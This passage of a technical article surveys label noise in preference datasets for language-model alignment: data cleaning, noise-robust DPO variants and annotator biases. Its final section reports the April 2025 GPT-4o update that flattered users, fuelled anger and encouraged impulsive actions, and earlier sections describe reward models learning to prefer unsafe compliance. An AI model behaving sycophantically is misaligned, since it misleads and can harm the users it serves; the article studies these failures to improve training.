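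The result may also be partly circular. If reward models choose the training data and another reward model grades the outcome, a shared bias toward some style would look like better alignment. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, and majority removal still came first on HH-RLHF. But one of the two is closely related to a reward model on the committee. The scores from this related model showed no improvement over the original UltraFeedback data for any cleaning method.

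Using the same model to clean the data and judge the results doesn't guarantee a high win-tie rate. GPT-4o did both with the same instructions, yet removing the pairs whose labels it disputed gave win-tie rates of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also had people judge 50 HH-RLHF comparisons and report that these people largely agreed with GPT-4o.

### Why removal usually beats reversal

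Five of the flagging methods in PrefCleanBench come in both a removing and a reversing version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal led to a higher average reward than reversal in 16 of them. Reversal led to a lower average reward than leaving the data uncleaned in 17 of the 20.

Yeh and Li point out that reversal addresses only one of the six sources of unreliability. They read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee's majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to these prompts tended to be generic or invented, so neither deserved to be preferred. Some other flagged labels were already correct.

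Simple counting supports this explanation. Suppose a method flags 100 pairs and 70 of their labels are wrong. Keeping the pairs gives 30 right labels and 70 wrong ones, reversing the labels gives 70 right and 30 wrong, and removing the pairs leaves no labels at all. If wrong labels were the only problem, removal would always rank between the other two options. Reversal would be best when most of the flagged labels were wrong, and keeping them would be best when most were right.

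Unanimously disputed labels on HH-RLHF follow that pattern. The average reward was 6.00 with the labels kept, 6.28 with the pairs removed and 6.84 with the labels reversed. The 2024 experiment gave the same order, at 5.30, 5.49 and 6.00. This is good evidence that most of these labels mark the worse response as better, and it supports the part of the SAC rule that reverses them.

When a majority was enough to flag a label, removal beat both alternatives on all four datasets. Wrong labels alone can't explain this. Either the flagged pairs do harm whichever response is labelled as chosen, or the model benefits from training on less data. Harm either way is plausible because the models first learn to imitate the chosen responses. If both responses explain how to rob a neighbour, reversing the label only changes which instructions the model imitates.

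Yeh and Li's explanation for why the committee did better than GPT-4o alone is less convincing. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has about an even chance of siding with the label and keeping the pair, whereas a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. But the committee removes a pair only if at least four of its six members oppose the label. If each vote were an independent coin toss, that would happen 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. The committee's advantage must come from something else, perhaps better judgement of which response is worse.

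The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to understand. Reversing the labels that most of the committee disputed cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.18. Removing only the unanimously disputed pairs cut it to 3.27, yet removing a larger set that includes all of those pairs raised the reward to 8.48. Yeh and Li don't explain this, and label quality alone is unlikely to be the cause. The bad results are so close together that the models may have failed in the same way during training, which repeated runs could confirm.

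### Reversing labels that record real preferences

Reversing labels is more likely to work when all the flagged pairs have the same fault. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such groups without deciding in advance what to look for. The method converts both responses in a pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much that feature affects annotators' choices between responses of equal length.

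They applied the method to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. In the LMArena votes, the feature with the strongest influence was refusal, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was most pronounced, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

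Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this feature most strongly and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Its results on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

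Those 1,000 votes probably recorded the users' preferences accurately, yet reversing them produced a reward model closer to what a developer would want. The original model scored far below chance, which suggests that it had learned a consistent preference for unsafe answers. Removing the pairs might have weakened that preference without teaching the opposite one, but the main experiment tested neither removal nor reversing 1,000 labels at random.

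The same correction would fix less in HH-RLHF, where engaging with violent or illegal requests *lowered* a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Annotators there penalized expressions of uncertainty and deflections just as heavily. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

### Better labels or less data

Neither PrefCleanBench nor the 2024 experiment included a control that removes the same number of pairs at random. The omission matters most for the method that kept only 6,000 complex prompts. This method counts the topics and tasks that a tagging model finds in each prompt and ignores the responses and the label. On HH-RLHF, it discards more than 96% of the data. Its win-tie rate was still 76%, compared with 70.5% for majority removal, but its average reward was lower (6.72 against 7.29). Choosing 6,000 varied prompts gave similar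 results, with a win-tie rate of 69.5% and an average reward of 6.77.

Much of the benefit on HH-RLHF is therefore available without checking any labels. Complex prompts may happen to have better labels or better responses. A model may also do better with less training on this dataset. At Yeh and Li's batch size, one pass through the full dataset takes about 2,500 DPO updates, while 6,000 pairs take fewer than 100, so the model stays much closer to its starting point. HH-RLHF's responses came from Anthropic's models of 2022 and earlier, and a newer model may have little to gain from imitating them. Training on a random sample of 6,000 prompts would show how much the selection contributes.

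Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because the two approaches differ in how well they carry over to other models. With phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the 6,000 complex prompts from HH-RLHF led to a win-tie rate of 39.5% and an average reward of 4.38. The average reward was 5.63 with uncleaned data and 6.29 after majority removal. Across all five base models and four datasets, the complex prompts improved the average reward in 10 of 20 cases, and majority removal improved it in 15.

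*When Data is the Algorithm* describes UltraMix, a mixture of five preference datasets with noisy and redundant examples removed. It is 30% smaller than the best single dataset and leads to better results on key benchmarks, but these results don't isolate the effect of removing noise, because mixing the datasets and removing duplicates may also have contributed.

Gao, Li and colleagues offer a different reason removal might help in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They found that models learn preference pairs in a consistent order across training runs, and they argue that the hardest pairs hinder alignment because they exceed the model's capacity. Pairs that divide a committee are probably often hard ones, so a cleaning rule could help by removing difficult examples whose labels are correct. If so, small models should benefit most. Yeh and Li's results on HH-RLHF give little sign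 of that. Majority removal raised the average reward by 1.42 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.29 for an eight-billion-parameter one.

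## What label noise does to the trained model

Cleaning a dataset is worthwhile only if its bad labels would harm the trained model. The harm is easiest to calculate when every label has the same chance of being reversed.

### Random reversals weaken a preference

Suppose that one of two responses is better, that any careful annotator would choose it, and that accidents reverse each label with probability $\epsilon$, which is below one half. Let $\Delta$ be the better response's score minus the worse one's. A correct label gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and a reversed label gives $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the expected loss is:

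$$L(\Delta) = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\epsilon)$. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero, which happens when $\sigma(\Delta)=1-\epsilon$, or:

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

Random noise shrinks the learned preference without reversing it. Without noise, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no best margin. At a noise rate of 25%, the best margin is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. At 40% it is 0.41, and it reaches zero only at 50%.

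Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a more general result that allows for differences in taste. If a share $p$ of careful annotators would choose a response and a share $\epsilon$ of labels are reversed, the best-fitting model predicts a share of $(1-\epsilon)p+\epsilon(1-p)$. They trained a reward model on a long stream of labels for a single pair of responses. Its predicted preference for the better response settled near 80% with 20% of the labels reversed, and near 60% with 40% reversed, as the formula predicts.

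Under DPO, a preference weakened by label noise can still change the model a great deal. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the better response over the worse one, relative to the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ requires a larger change to reach the same margin. With 25% noise, the best margin is $\log 3$. Reaching it multiplies the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, when $\beta=0.1$, and by 9 when $\beta=0.5$.

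### Why real training can do worse

The calculation assumes many labels for each pair, whereas HH-RLHF has only one. The model can still average out errors by learning what similar pairs have in common, but a large model can also memorize individual pairs. It then lowers its loss on a mislabelled pair by preferring the worse response more and more strongly, with no correct labels for the same pair to offset the error. DPO makes this more likely because it gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model.

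Stopping training early limits memorization. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model trained for a limited number of steps can tolerate a lot of random noise, provided the data has a simple structure. They treat the model's internal representations of prompts as points on a high-dimensional sphere that form two clusters. One answer is right for every prompt in the first cluster, and the opposite answer for every prompt in the second. They also assume that each label is flipped at random, independently of the others, and that training ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

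If the clusters are far enough apart and the noise rate satisfies

$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, $d$ the number of dimensions, $\gamma$ a measure of how tight the clusters are, and $c$ a constant. The noise rate appears only in the condition, so below the threshold the guarantee is the same for 5% noise as for 30%. The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the data. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is practically zero when $\gamma=2$, but it is 0.47 when $\gamma=1/8$, which leaves almost no guarantee.

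Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama models to endorse or reject statements, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. One set of statements expressed willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate), and Llama-3.1-8B represented its two sides as far apart. Accuracy on that set withstood more label noise than accuracy on statements about removing safety precautions, where the two sides were closer together. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated both sets less clearly and was also less robust to noise. These experiments support the theory, but choosing between two fixed answers is much simpler than comparing two free-form replies.

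### Adding noise on purpose

Open-ended text is harder to study because nobody knows the correct labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, therefore treated a reward model's scores as the truth. They studied two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering prompts from HH-RLHF's helpful split, and trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on the human labels for each. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which made four pairs, and the reward model labelled them.

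The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, in steps of five percentage points, and trained the smaller model with DPO. They compared three kinds of noise. The first reversed labels purely at random, the second was more likely to reverse a label when the two responses had close scores, and the third added random error to each response's score before the scores were compared.

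The win rate here is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50% it did worse than the starting model. All three kinds of noise were similarly harmful. A stronger drift penalty did not help in general, and more dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) made results significantly worse.

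A ten-point increase in label noise can lower win rate by 30 points, but only when the labels are already close to random. Later papers often repeat this finding but tend to omit that condition. Over most of the 20% to 40% noise range that Gao and colleagues consider typical, win rate falls much more slowly as noise increases.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the errors people make. The reward model learned from human labels, so any bias those labels share became part of the "truth". Two of the three kinds of noise depend on the scores, but none consistently favours a particular style of response. The conclusion that the rate of noise matters, but not the type, therefore holds only for errors that cancel out on average.

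### Correcting the loss

If the noise rate is known, a developer can undo the shrinkage without finding the bad labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss with:

$$\hat{\mathcal L} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

$\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary loss with the label as given, and $\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. At a noise rate of 25%, the formula multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.5 and subtracts half the reversed-label loss.

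In the earlier example of advice about the dog and cat, a margin of 1 gives an ordinary loss of 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. The corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. When one label in four is reversed, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

The two possible losses are now 2 apart instead of 1, so the correction makes the variance four times as large. In general, the variance grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues find the same factor in their bounds on how much data training requires. Robust DPO requires roughly four times as many pairs at 25% noise as DPO does with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%. These bounds apply to a simplified model whose starting version already produces varied enough responses.

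The correction also gives more weight to every label, including the reversed ones. At 25% noise it adds 0.5 to each weight, so in the example the weight rises from 0.27 to 0.77 for a correct label and from 0.73 to 1.23 for a reversed one. The correction works because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, but it doesn't stop a model from memorizing a particular reversed label.

Underestimating or overestimating the noise rate can cause problems. If the true rate is 25% and the developer assumes 10%, the best margin is still finite, at about 1.47. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 25%, the expected loss falls without limit as the margin grows, which pushes the model towards extreme confidence. The theory assumes the rate is known, but in practice the researchers propose tuning it by cross-validation.

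One test of robust DPO trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge and 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 0.88 and robust DPO earned 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. This experiment used exactly the kind of noise the robust DPO formula assumes. On HH-RLHF, with an assumed noise rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

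Wang and colleagues propose a loss, UDPO, that is more forgiving of a wrong guess. In theory it still has the right optimum if the developer assumes too much noise. But the proof treats one response as better with certainty, so any disagreement between annotators counts as error. They tested it on part of HH-RLHF's helpful split with Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-5 judged each trained model against its starting version:

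| Training method | Win rate, no added reversals | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, reversing another 40% at random would bring the noise rate to 45%. The model trained with ordinary DPO still beat the starting model about 70% of the time, which fits the prediction that random noise weakens a preference without reversing it. The noise-tolerant methods had a much larger advantage over DPO with heavy added noise than with the original labels. Some small differences are probably due to chance, since IPO did better with 20% of the labels reversed than with none.

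### Estimating the noise during training

Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), gives little weight to labels that the model rates as improbable. It multiplies a label's usual influence by $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}$, where $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the labelled order. Here $\gamma$ is a setting, normally 2, unrelated to the clusters in Im and Li's theorem. In the dog-and-cat example, this reduces the influence of the correct label from 0.27 to 0.14 and that of the reversed label from 0.73 to 0.05, so the reversed label now has less influence than the correct one. Its influence approaches zero as the model's margin against it grows.

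Because the fitted model mostly reflects the clean labels, a formula can estimate the share of the data that the model does not explain. The method takes that share as the noise rate and flags the same share of pairs, starting with those whose labels the model gives the lowest probability. It assumes that a correct model would give reversed labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable for clear mistakes but not for close calls, where a correct model would give either label a substantial probability.

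For HH-RLHF, the estimated noise rate was about 25%. This is close to the 26% of labels that most of the Wisconsin committee opposed, which Im and Li cite as evidence of more than 25% noise, but the committee's figure measures disagreement rather than error. The 25% could be too low, because in the film-review task the estimates were accurate up to 20% noise and then levelled off. When the true rate there was 40%, the default setting gave 24%, and a setting of 6 gave 41%. The method did much better on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality responses, but the right order is usually much more obvious there than in the original dataset. The 25% could also be too high, if the method counts close calls as errors.

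Many of the flagged pairs were not mislabeled. Fujisawa and colleagues read examples and found prompts that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the requested information. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate for every training method they tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. As with PrefCleanBench, some of that gain may not come from removing wrong labels.

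### Letting the noise vary between pairs

A single noise rate is unrealistic, because some comparisons are harder than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own probability of reversal, $\epsilon_x$. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates it from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the language model finds them, and the margin between their implied rewards. It then trains on this loss, where $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled order:

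$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon_x)\,p+\epsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

If $\epsilon_x$ is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training. If it is above 0.5, training favours the opposite of the labelled order. The method alternates between updating the noise estimates and updating the language model, so each depends on the other. The proof that the noise estimates converge assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences.

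FA-DPO performs very well on simulated label errors. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, a one-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the best rival method. But the simulation reversed labels using the same kind of formula that FA-DPO fits, and FA-DPO's estimates of the reversal probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values. With the original labels, its ranking accuracy was 2.3 points above the best rival's, but its win rate was 0.15 points below ordinary DPO's. On Golden HH, its win rate was 0.35 points above the best rival's. Natural errors either did little harm in these tests or did not follow the patterns that FA-DPO can detect.

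Treating every label as either correct or reversed also fails to account for pairs of equally bad responses. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a tie as a third option. It compares each pair's margin with recent margins in training and divides the pair's weight among three losses: one for the labelled order, one for the reverse order, and one that keeps the margin near zero. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. On HH-RLHF prompts, its win rate ranged from 46% for a small Qwen model to 65% for a larger one. A tie can mean that both responses are good, that both are bad, or that the model can't distinguish between them. The method treats all three cases alike, which avoids teaching a false preference but doesn't supply a good response when both are bad.

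With several labels per pair, a developer can use disagreement among annotators instead of the model's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues estimate how reliable each annotator is and which answer is most likely correct, repeating both steps until the estimates settle. They drop likely ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If the annotators are equally reliable, a pair with a three-to-two vote still gets about 58% of the weight of a pair with a unanimous vote. On the MultiPref dataset, the method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about one point on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

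HH-RLHF lacks the repeated labels this method requires. The method also handles shared mistakes poorly because it judges an annotator's reliability largely by agreement with others. If most annotators trust confident prose, an annotator who checks the facts will look unreliable.

### Errors that point the same way

The random-noise formula fails when errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose 10% of a dataset consists of pairs like the earlier one, in which the confident false answer wins 62% of comparisons. In the other 90%, 20% of labels are wrong. The overall noise rate is only about 24%, but the model still learns to prefer the false answer in the affected pairs.

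Robust DPO would make this worse. With an assumed noise rate of 25%, it treats the minority of correct labels in those pairs as random errors and corrects for them. The model's best prediction of how often people prefer the false answer then rises from 62% to 74%. Methods that rely on the model's own margins can fail in a similar way, because once the model has learned the bias, the accurate labels look wrong.

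Hosking and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected 1,500 responses. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each response was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rates.

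Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Combining several people's judgements of each response did not remove the bias. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), but this is weaker evidence, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not free of bias either.

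A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

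OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem. The ratings were not necessarily mistaken, since a thumbs-up can accurately record that someone enjoyed an answer and still be poor evidence that the answer was good for them. OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
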